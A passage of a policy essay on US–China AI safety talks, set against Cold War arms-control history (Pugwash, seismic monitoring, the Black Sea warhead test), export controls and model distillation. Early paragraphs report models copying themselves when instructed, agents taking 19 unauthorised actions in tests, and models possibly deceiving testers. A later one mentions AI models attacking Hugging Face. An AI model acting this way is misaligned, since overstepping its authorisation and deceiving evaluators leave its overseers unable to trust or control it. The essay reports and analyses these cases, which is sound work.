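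The evidence on weapons is less direct. The London signatories cited controlled studies in which AI helped people plan virology work substantially better than the internet alone, and reported that by mid-2025 AI could guide non-experts through some laboratory steps. Planning an experiment differs from designing a weapon, and part of the danger depends on practical skill. Still, the two are close enough that whether AI substantially helps people design weapons now depends on how "substantially" is defined.

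In a study described by BGR, models often managed to copy themselves when researchers gave them tools for operating a computer and told them to do it. Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who led the study, later signed the Shanghai statement. Because the models were following instructions, the study shows that they can copy themselves, but not that they would try to escape on their own. Self-improvement is harder to judge, because engineers at AI companies use models to help build the next ones, and "explicit human approval and assistance" could describe anything from close supervision to a single click to approve.

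Nobody can say whether a model has sought power "unduly". According to *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during controlled tests. Some people would call that power seeking, and others a clumsy way of finishing a task. The testers did notice the actions, which suggests that these models could not yet "consistently" deceive the people checking them. The deception line matters most because once a model can fool its testers, their results on the other four lines are no longer very reliable.

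## What does US–Soviet scientific dialogue in the Cold War show?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists gave their governments several usable ideas and two demonstrations, mostly when a leader was already looking for an agreement. But American scientists also spent years in friendly contact with Soviet colleagues without discovering that the Soviet Union had a huge secret biological weapons programme. This history only partly supports the scientists who drew up red lines for AI in Beijing in 2024. They opened their statement by writing that scientists and governments had worked together in the Cold War to help avert nuclear catastrophe.

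### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

The Pugwash Conferences, the best-known unofficial channel of the Cold War, grew out of a nuclear test accident. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with far more force than expected, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The next year Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on scientists from both blocs to meet. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, on the estate of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) reports that they came as individuals, not as representatives of governments. They wanted to influence governments, keep scientists in touch and educate the public. The conferences still meet, and in 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph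 Rotblat, who had run them for many years.

Pugwash's best-documented proposal concerned nuclear testing. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union suspected they would be spies. In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference suggested placing many sealed automatic recorders, or "black boxes", on each country's territory. An international authority would collect and read them and would then need "very few on-site inspections", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1962).

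Soviet officials took up the idea within weeks. By December Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were discussing by letter where to put the boxes, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of them to suit the Americans. But a British minister told Parliament that the boxes could not identify every tremor and that some inspections would still be necessary, according to Hansard (1962). In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year, but the United States wanted at least eight, the Federation of American Scientists reported. That August the two countries and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

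The black-box proposal shows how quickly an unofficial idea can travel, since it went from a private meeting to a head of government in about three months. It doesn't show that the idea worked, because the 1963 treaty did not need black boxes. A literature review summarised in the EA Forum's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in the treaty. Pugwash may have helped by keeping scientists and officials interested in a ban, but the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout gave both leaders stronger reasons to sign.

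### The treaty on missile defences

The claim that Pugwash influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles, rests on a change in Soviet experts' views. Many had thought that defending a country was obviously good. American scientists argued that if one side built defences, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. They also argued that each side would be tempted to strike first in a crisis, because its defences would work better against the few missiles the other side had left.

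Emanuel Adler's 1992 article *The emergence of cooperation* traces this reasoning to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share a view of a problem, and argues that this community played a key role in spreading the idea of arms control to other countries. Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* follows the Soviet side. He found that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but became more sympathetic that year, after smaller private meetings. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits while a military member of his delegation argued against them. A review in Physics Today calls the book's case for the scientists' influence powerful.

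In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) also reports on a September 1972 assessment he found among the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet scientist. In it, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. But he was writing to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences about a project he had taken part in, so he had a reason to overstate its influence.

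The evidence is weakest on whether the scientists influenced Soviet leaders. In June 1967, three years after the private meetings, Premier Alexei Kosygin angrily rejected the American argument when President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary put it to him. Soviet leaders later accepted it, but by then they had heard it from American officials too. They also wanted an agreement with Washington and may have concluded that their own defences would never work, in which case the treaty required them to give up little. Historians have found hardly any record of a scientist making the argument to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader. Kubbig (1998) describes the Pugwash scientists as "icebreakers" who provided a valuable forum but had limited influence, which is about as much as the documents support. The scientists probably made the argument familiar in Moscow before the leaders needed it.

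### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan administration officials refused. They suggested that the Soviet Union might be cheating with small explosions at its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, according to the memoir *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021).

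Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, wanted to use instruments to answer the charge. He was also one of Gorbachev's close advisers, though von Hippel (2013) recalls that his American contacts did not know this when they first worked with him. In May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed joint seismic stations around the test sites in both countries. Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement with the NRDC. The first American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

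The team chose three sites on granite hills, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the design. At each site the team drilled a hole 70 to 100 metres deep for one seismometer, away from surface vibrations, and built a buried vault for others. The permanent equipment would take 250 readings a second, enough to detect vibrations of up to 100 cycles a second. Soviet staff would operate the stations, with Americans based at Karkaralinsk. The plan included three matching stations in Nevada and eastern California.

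The high frequencies mattered because they can reveal a small explosion that an earthquake would otherwise hide. Von Hippel and his co-authors give an example from 14 September 1979, when an array in Norway recorded a distant earthquake and a half-kiloton Soviet test at almost the same time. The earthquake drowned out the test at the low frequencies seismologists normally use for earthquakes, but the test stood out clearly at slightly higher frequencies. In July 1986 the temporary equipment at Karkaralinsk recorded an earthquake 626 kilometres away with a clear signal up to 30 cycles a second, the highest frequency its filter let through.

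The stations also let scientists study how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which affected a bitter argument about cheating. Since 1974 the two countries had agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, Y, in kilotons from the magnitude of its waves, m. Commonly used formulas for hard rock are

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y at Semipalatinsk, and m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y in Nevada.

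A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons therefore has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst using the Nevada formula would convert that magnitude to about 470 kilotons and conclude that Moscow had tested at three times the limit. Seismologists had already suspected such a difference between the Soviet and Nevada sites, and on-site measurements could reduce the uncertainty.

In September 1987, with three members of Congress watching, the team set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons near the test site to show how sensitive the stations were. It repeated the demonstration in Nevada the following April.

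The stations could help confirm that the Soviet Union was not testing, but they could not measure the tests it did hold. When it prepared to resume testing in February 1987, it ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to the Associated Press' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. Cochran had unsuccessfully asked Gorbachev in person to let them keep it running.

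The American instruments that a private project placed in Kazakhstan had a political effect. In August 1986, the US House of Representatives voted to stop American nuclear tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Paine, the congressional aide who devised the measure, recalls in *Christopher Paine Oral History* that the vote was "a complete surprise" even to supporters of a test ban. The instruments had been in Kazakhstan for only a month, so the House was responding to Soviet openness more than to any data. The Senate took another six years to agree to a moratorium. In 1988, the two governments measured each other's explosions at the test sites. The private project may not have caused this, but it had shown that Soviet officials would let in American experts and their equipment.

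Velikhov used the 1987 trip to settle another dispute. He took the American visitors to an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the US government said violated the ABM Treaty. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar, unsuitable for directing a missile defence. But the treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation and the government began to demolish the radar.

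### A warhead on the Black Sea

The second experiment dealt with ship-launched cruise missiles. The Soviet Union wanted to limit those with nuclear warheads, and American officials replied that nobody could tell them apart from conventional ones without intrusive inspection. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy anchored the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta with one nuclear missile in its launch tubes and let American and Soviet scientists try seven detectors on it. Cochran (2011) says in *The Black Sea Experiment* that Gorbachev ordered the warhead to be made available over the objections of a leading Soviet weapon designer.

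| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium gamma-ray detector | On the launch tube, about 70 cm from the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Three other portable gamma-ray detectors, two Soviet and one American | Aboard the ship | Less precise; added nothing to the American germanium results |
| Soviet helicopters with neutron detectors | Flying past the ship | Detected the plutonium from about 70 metres |
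| Large Soviet gamma-ray detector | On a vessel alongside | Could not separate the warhead from radioactivity in the ship's steel |
| Soviet gamma-ray "telescope" | On shore | Detected nothing at that distance |

Soviet officials had limited the American measurement to ten minutes, with a KGB officer standing over the scientists. By adding "calibration" periods, they got about 24. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, recorded 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead and 11 on the open deck. They then calculated how far away a detector could be and still notice the warhead. Radiation weakens with the square of distance, so the greatest distance is

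r_max = r × √((C − B) ÷ (C_min − B)),

where r is the distance at which they measured, C the count there, B the background and C_min the lowest count that an inspector would treat as a sign of a warhead. They measured from 0.73 metres and put the background at the launch tube at 22 counts a second. If the background were the same everywhere, an inspector could act on a count only 5% above it, and the formula gives about 13 metres. But the background on the *Slava* varied by a factor of two. An inspector who waited for a count twice the background, to avoid false alarms, would have to come within about 3 metres. A larger detector would not help, because it would pick up more background too. By looking for the particular energies that uranium-235 and plutonium-239 emit, an inspector could probably identify the warhead from 4 metres.

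The helicopters did much better because steel and sea water give off few neutrons. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that the Soviet navy already had. Soviet scientists later told Cochran that the navy had used it to spy on American ships and could count the unshielded warheads on deck almost exactly. However, a navy could hide a warhead from all these methods by putting shielding around it.

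The American team thought a short reading would not reveal the warhead's design, but the Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California compared the published readings with their library of American designs and worked out the general type of warhead. Cochran thinks this did the Soviet Union no harm and that Chinese scientists may have done the same analysis.

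The experiment did not produce an agreement. When Cochran proposed that both navies store such weapons on land, General Colin Powell, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied in December 1989 that nobody had found an effective way to verify it. Less than two years later, President George H. W. Bush took tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships anyway. Gorbachev followed within days, and neither asked for verification. The Soviet Union's approaching collapse probably influenced them far more than the measurements on the *Slava*.

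The sale of Soviet bomb uranium is a better-documented result of unofficial dialogue. At an unofficial workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that his country dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia did this with 500 tons, enough for roughly 20,000 warheads, and earned about $17 billion. It is rare to know, as we do here, who proposed an idea, to which official and on what occasion. Moscow's urgent need for money also helped bring about the sale.

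### Hotlines, accident agreements and locks

Governments agreed on the measures that dealt most directly with accidents, though outsiders had suggested some of them. The physicist Leo Szilard, who attended the first Pugwash meeting, proposed a direct line to Khrushchev in 1960, but nothing came of it until the Cuban missile crisis two years later, when messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a teleprinter link in June 1963. When Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Johnson used the link to tell Kosygin why American aircraft were flying towards the ship.

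The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is a useful model for the AI incident channel because it specifies what each government must do. Each promised to notify the other at once of an accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also had to give notice if its warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create such a risk. Certain missile launches towards the other's territory required advance notice. The country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless. The September 2026 texts on AI contain no such triggers or duties.

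In 1972 the US and Soviet navies agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing each other. Captains were not to simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine searchlights at their bridges, and they had to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close together. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not stop, and in February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The agreement lasted largely because the officers who applied it also had to sail near each other, and could discuss a collision without having to address wider Cold War disputes.

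The United States also publicly shared an idea for making nuclear weapons safer. In the early 1960s it began to fit some of its weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming them without authorisation. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. He explained what they were for but not how they worked. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks, though it is unclear how much the speech influenced that. Sharing the idea carried little risk for the United States, because a lock on a Soviet weapon made an unauthorised launch less likely without making the weapon more powerful.

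### The weapons programme that scientists missed

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. Millionshchikov listed it among Pugwash's successes. Within about two years of the signing, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and drugs and secretly developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was one of the programme's main promoters. Velikhov later arranged the seismic stations through the same academy.

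In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Soviet doctors repeated this explanation to American scientists, most fully during a visit to the United States in 1988. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long worked against biological weapons, examined their account and found it plausible. He had good reason to distrust official American accusations, because he had helped to show that "yellow rain", which the US government had described as a Soviet toxin weapon used in South-East Asia, was probably bee droppings.

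But this time the accusation was true. In October 1989, three months after the American scientists had put their detector on a Soviet warhead, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team published a map of where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, and animals had died further along the same line.

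The Soviet doctors had medical records and autopsy findings to discuss, and some of them may have believed what they said. American scientists could question them closely but could not visit the laboratory or map the deaths. In Kazakhstan, the Americans had their own instruments in the ground. This difference in access explains more than the honesty of the people involved does, since Soviet officials controlled access in both cases and wanted the Americans to see one site and not the other.

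### The US–China laboratory exchanges

American weapons laboratories tried something similar with China in the mid-1990s. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia met counterparts from the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They kept to subjects such as verifying a test ban and preventing the theft of nuclear material. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated equipment for guarding and tracking such material at an institute near Beijing.

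The exchanges ended the next year. In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, led by Christopher Cox, published a report that accused China of stealing secrets about seven American warheads and described scientific visits as an opportunity for Chinese intelligence. Los Alamos had already dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist whom investigators suspected of spying. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in 2000, after nine months in jail, he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information. American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, but they were unsure how much the information had helped. China also suspended arms control talks after the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in May 1999.

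No public evidence links the theft of warhead secrets to the laboratory exchanges, but in 1999 no American politician wanted to defend meetings with Chinese weapon designers. An accusation at the wrong moment that China had stolen a model would leave an AI exchange between CAISI and a Chinese laboratory just as politically vulnerable, even if the participants had discussed only safety.

### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

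Writers on AI disagree about how far to take the nuclear comparison. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in 2019 that expert communities had helped bring about nuclear arms control and could do the same for military AI. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, argued in 2023 that the nuclear model of governance "won't work for AI". They were answering proposals for an international agency to inspect AI, like the one that inspects nuclear material, so their objection applies less to hotlines or meetings between scientists. In a 2023 essay, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison urged leaders to learn from the nuclear age but warned that private companies lead AI development, and that AI is harder to observe than nuclear weapons and moves too fast for long negotiations.

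The accident agreements are harder to copy for AI because private companies are involved. In 1971 each government owned every nuclear weapon in its country, and its own officers would have been the first to know if one went missing. The first people to know about an AI accident would work for a company, which also has to consider its customers and competitors.

AI models are also harder to count than nuclear warheads, although the Black Sea experiment showed that counting warheads was difficult too. Most of the detectors needed to be within a few metres of an unshielded warhead on a ship whose crew was cooperating. An AI model is a set of files that gives off no radiation and that someone can copy without removing the original. Nuclear tests were easier to monitor than warheads because they shook the ground in other countries. An AI accident that reaches foreign computers could also be detected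 abroad, so two governments would find it easier to agree on warnings about such accidents than on limits to what each may keep in its own data centres.

Like biology, AI has far more civilian uses than a nuclear warhead. Biopreparat could hide a weapons programme because the same skills and equipment also produced vaccines. An American visitor to a Chinese AI company could likewise learn a lot about its safety tests without learning anything about what the army does with the same model. This makes the biological weapons case a better guide than the test ban to how much trust friendly scientists can create, though it is less encouraging.

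Fear after the Cuban missile crisis pushed the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a hotline eight months later, although the physicist Leo Szilard had proposed one earlier. AI has caused some alarming incidents but no comparable crisis, yet Trump and Xi have already agreed on a channel for discussing it. They may have acted with more foresight than Kennedy and Khrushchev, or they may have agreed easily because they had not yet decided what the channel would require.

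Scientists' access to leaders also differs between the two cases. Velikhov could win approval for the seismic stations over a weekend because Gorbachev trusted him and wanted to end the arms race. Evangelista doubts that the same conditions exist in China, and asks whether scientists there have such access and whether the leadership could follow their advice if the security establishment objected. Andrew Yao, a founder of IDAIS, received a personal letter from Xi in 2024, but it praised his teaching and research. Scientists can also use their access to promote weapons, as Ovchinnikov did with germ weapons.

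Evangelista also points out that the Soviet economy was in relative decline, which made saving money on weapons attractive, while China's has been growing relative to America's. He notes that private contact with Soviet scientists was rare and therefore special, whereas Chinese and American researchers meet often. As a result, a joint statement by scientists may impress leaders less. But American and Chinese AI researchers already know each other's work, a familiarity that Pugwash took years to build.

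The methods that depended least on trust are the easiest to apply to AI. Like the 1971 agreement, a notification agreement can list the events that require notice. The people who handle incidents can meet every year even when their leaders are in dispute, as the US and Soviet navies did. Governments can also publish the idea behind a safeguard without its design, although this takes more care with AI because a method for controlling a model may also make the model more useful.

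Cochran also concludes from his two experiments that a demonstration in front of politicians and reporters has far more effect than a report. American and Chinese testers could hold such a demonstration by running the same safety tests on a model whose weights anyone can download and comparing their results in public. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model. Like the seismometers in Kazakhstan, the demonstration would prove only that the two sides can measure the same thing together. A government could still order the visitors to switch off their equipment before the most important tests.

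## What stands in the way of a substantive agreement?

American and Chinese laboratories could test a public model together without giving much up. A promise to limit what either country builds would be far harder, and the two governments have not made one. The main obstacle is rivalry, because each government fears losing its position if it accepts limits. Export controls are the next largest obstacle. Chinese officials treat them as proof that Washington wants to hold China back, and American officials refuse to negotiate over them. Domestic politics also matters a great deal, especially the White House's opposition to the regulation that an American promise would require. Mismatched institutions slow the talks, and the ambiguity of the Chinese word for "safety" is probably the least serious problem.

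### When restraint pays

A table with invented numbers shows when mutual restraint can last. Each government either restrains its most dangerous AI work or races ahead. In each cell, the first number is the result's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

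If both restrain, neither gains by breaking the agreement, because it would get 3 instead of 4. Mutual restraint is therefore stable. But a race is stable too, because a government that stopped while the other carried on would get 0 instead of 2. The choice depends on trust. If p is the probability that the other side keeps its word, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only if

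4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3.

A government that sees more than one chance in three of cheating will race, even though it would prefer that both held back.

Whether a government would show restraint depends on what it believes about AI. If both governments thought a race more dangerous, and valued it at 1 instead of 2, each would need to be only 50% sure that the other would show restraint before doing the same. A government that thought falling behind would be disastrous, and valued restraining alone at −2 instead of 0, would need to be 80% sure. One that valued winning alone at 5 instead of 3 would race whatever it expected the other to do.

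Prominent Americans often talk as if winning, or not losing, mattered most. In September 2026 Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, as Castillo and Chan reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). According to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026), China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, describes a race in which the two countries keep catching up with each other and nobody loses, which is an obvious way for the country that is behind to describe it.

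Governments decide more than once whether to show restraint, and they can respond if the other side cheats. This makes restraint easier if they can detect cheating, but with AI they often can't. The same reasoning helps explain why the United States and China agreed on the incident channel first. A government that sends an honest warning loses little if the other side later stays silent.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

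Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American, on 3 December 2026. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated this lag from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In October, the research group Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models in hacking at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Neither comparison includes the stronger models that American companies have built but not released, so the gap between American and Chinese laboratories is probably wider.

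China is much further behind in chips. On 20 November Bessent said that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported. He has an interest in saying so, but Chinese companies would have little reason to rent American chips abroad if they could get enough good ones at home.

Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, so a limit on AI development could hurt either side. If American companies paused for half a year and Chinese ones didn't, the Chinese might take the lead, although they would have no newer American models to copy. If both countries froze their computing power at current levels, China would be left with much less than the United States. Trump has already warned that any regulation of AI would help China, while Beijing says that Washington wants to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends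 on US-China cooperation* (2026).

The reaction to Amodei's essay shows how this suspicion affects safety proposals. He said a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. From an American point of view, the two positions were consistent, since a secure lead would give American companies time to slow down. But China would have had to slow down and stay behind, and would have gained little except a lower risk of disaster. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

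When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. He accepted a warning line, which would hardly slow the United States in the AI race, but resisted limits that might slow it a lot.

### How export controls enter the talks

Chinese officials brought up American restrictions at Woodside and in Geneva, and the United States added another in November 2026. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, as Trump left for Asia. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen.

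The United States already barred China from buying the most advanced chips, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres elsewhere. Now a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. A company needs many times that number to train a frontier model. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, to stop dealers there from passing them on.

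The rule seems likely to slow Chinese developers. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, may have to postpone its next flagship model until 2027. Both forecasts come from unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the forecasts are right, American supporters of the controls will have even less reason to trade the controls for safety promises.

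Beijing argues that the controls contradict cooperation. Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" that went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule deviated from the "important consensus" between the presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

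Xie had argued more broadly, in an interview around the start of October, that "technological decoupling, enclosure, and self-isolation" were the real source of risk. He cited the July break-in at Hugging Face, when the company used a Chinese open-weight model to help stop the OpenAI models that were attacking it. Xie took this as proof that openness makes both countries safer and that a technological "iron curtain" would deprive them of each other's help.

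Washington replies that safety and competition are separate subjects. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Cold War partly supports him. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union for decades, yet Washington and Moscow still agreed on a hotline, accident notices and limits on missiles. But access to chips largely determines which AI models China can train, while the embargo did not determine how many missiles Moscow could build. A narrow agreement on warnings can survive the dispute over chips more easily than an agreement on what each country may develop.

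The Trump administration has also mixed the two subjects itself. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the administration held back from blacklisting the Chinese developer before a meeting with Xi, to avoid raising tensions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Bessent therefore runs both the American side of the AI Dialogue and a department that helped write the latest controls, so his Chinese counterparts can hardly be expected to ignore those controls when they talk to him about AI.

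Beijing's complaint has weaknesses too. The published September agreement on AI contains no promise about chips, so the "consensus" that the rule supposedly breaks must be either about trade or unpublished. Xi also did not act as if the rule had ruined the relationship. Two days after the rule became public, he met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, a courtesy he had not shown any other foreign leader since taking power, as Ng reported. The controls have not stopped the two governments from meeting in 2026, but they have probably limited what the meetings can be about.

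Beijing may also be losing interest in a trade of chips for safety. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own. If China will go without the chips Washington already offers, it may want only better ones, which Washington is least likely to sell.

### The dispute over copying models

The second technology dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers everywhere do this with their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. American companies object when rivals do it secretly, using false accounts to get around the companies' terms and bans on Chinese users.

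On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation, the training of AI models on other models' outputs, "likely with Chinese government awareness". In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that the copying was at the core of the companies' strategy. Anthropic reported that accounts linked to Alibaba had exchanged more than 151 million messages with its models from May to July, and accounts linked to Moonshot more than 23 million. China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

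The ministry's denial is hard to accept in full. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using the output of American models. These documents don't establish how much copying contributed to any Chinese model, or that the government ordered it. Americans also disagree about some of the details. When a White House official said in July that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips and copied American models, Nvidia's chief executive disputed the claim, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

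Copying complicates safety talks because some of the material used to test a model also helps others copy it. An American laboratory might share long records of a frontier model's reasoning to show a Chinese laboratory how the model behaves under pressure. Those records are among the most useful things a copier can get, and the three agencies listed extracting a model's reasoning as one of the copying tactics. Any serious technical exchange would also have to include engineers from the companies accused of copying.

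This pressure may ease if the defences work. Anthropic said in October that its safeguards had cut the data available to copiers by 90% to 99%. A company confident that it can protect its models can discuss them more freely. In China the safeguards may have the opposite effect, at least for a while, because they are partly responsible for Z.AI's delay and Chinese developers will see them as another restriction.

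### Limits from domestic politics

An American promise to restrain frontier AI would bind companies only if the government made them comply. Trump opposes strong regulation of AI, so he can offer Xi meetings, warnings and exchanges of good practice much more easily than limits. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

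Congress mostly wants tougher export controls. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend them to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Democrats are also pushing for tougher controls, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for strict ones when the new Congress meets in January, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that talk most about safety, would not help a president who wanted to relax the controls either, since both say the United States must protect its lead.

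Some politicians also suspect that China is behind Americans' worry about AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has raised the concern that China is secretly turning American opinion against the technology to win the AI race. An official who argued for a joint limit would have to answer that charge as well as the usual objections about trusting Beijing.

Contact itself carries risks. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whom American intelligence suspects of spying. China calls the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think any secrets were lost. The affair had nothing to do with safety research, but it may make laboratory directors more wary of sending staff to Beijing.

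US law also restricts some contacts. The Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu in January 2025, so an American company needs a licence to give Zhipu unpublished technical information that the export rules cover. That could include details of a safety test. Congress has barred NASA from most direct cooperation with China since 2011, and it could do the same to CAISI if a joint project became unpopular.

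Beijing restricts contact as well. Early in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. Xi could make a promise more quickly than Trump because he faces no hostile legislature. But he has told the country for years that it must rely on its own technology, so a limit that seemed to come from Washington would be awkward to defend inside the party.

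### Institutions that don't match

China Daily reported that the AI talks of September 2026 took place within trade consultations. The negotiators would therefore have to rely on other people to carry out a technical agreement, and those people have a very different relationship with their government in China than in the United States.

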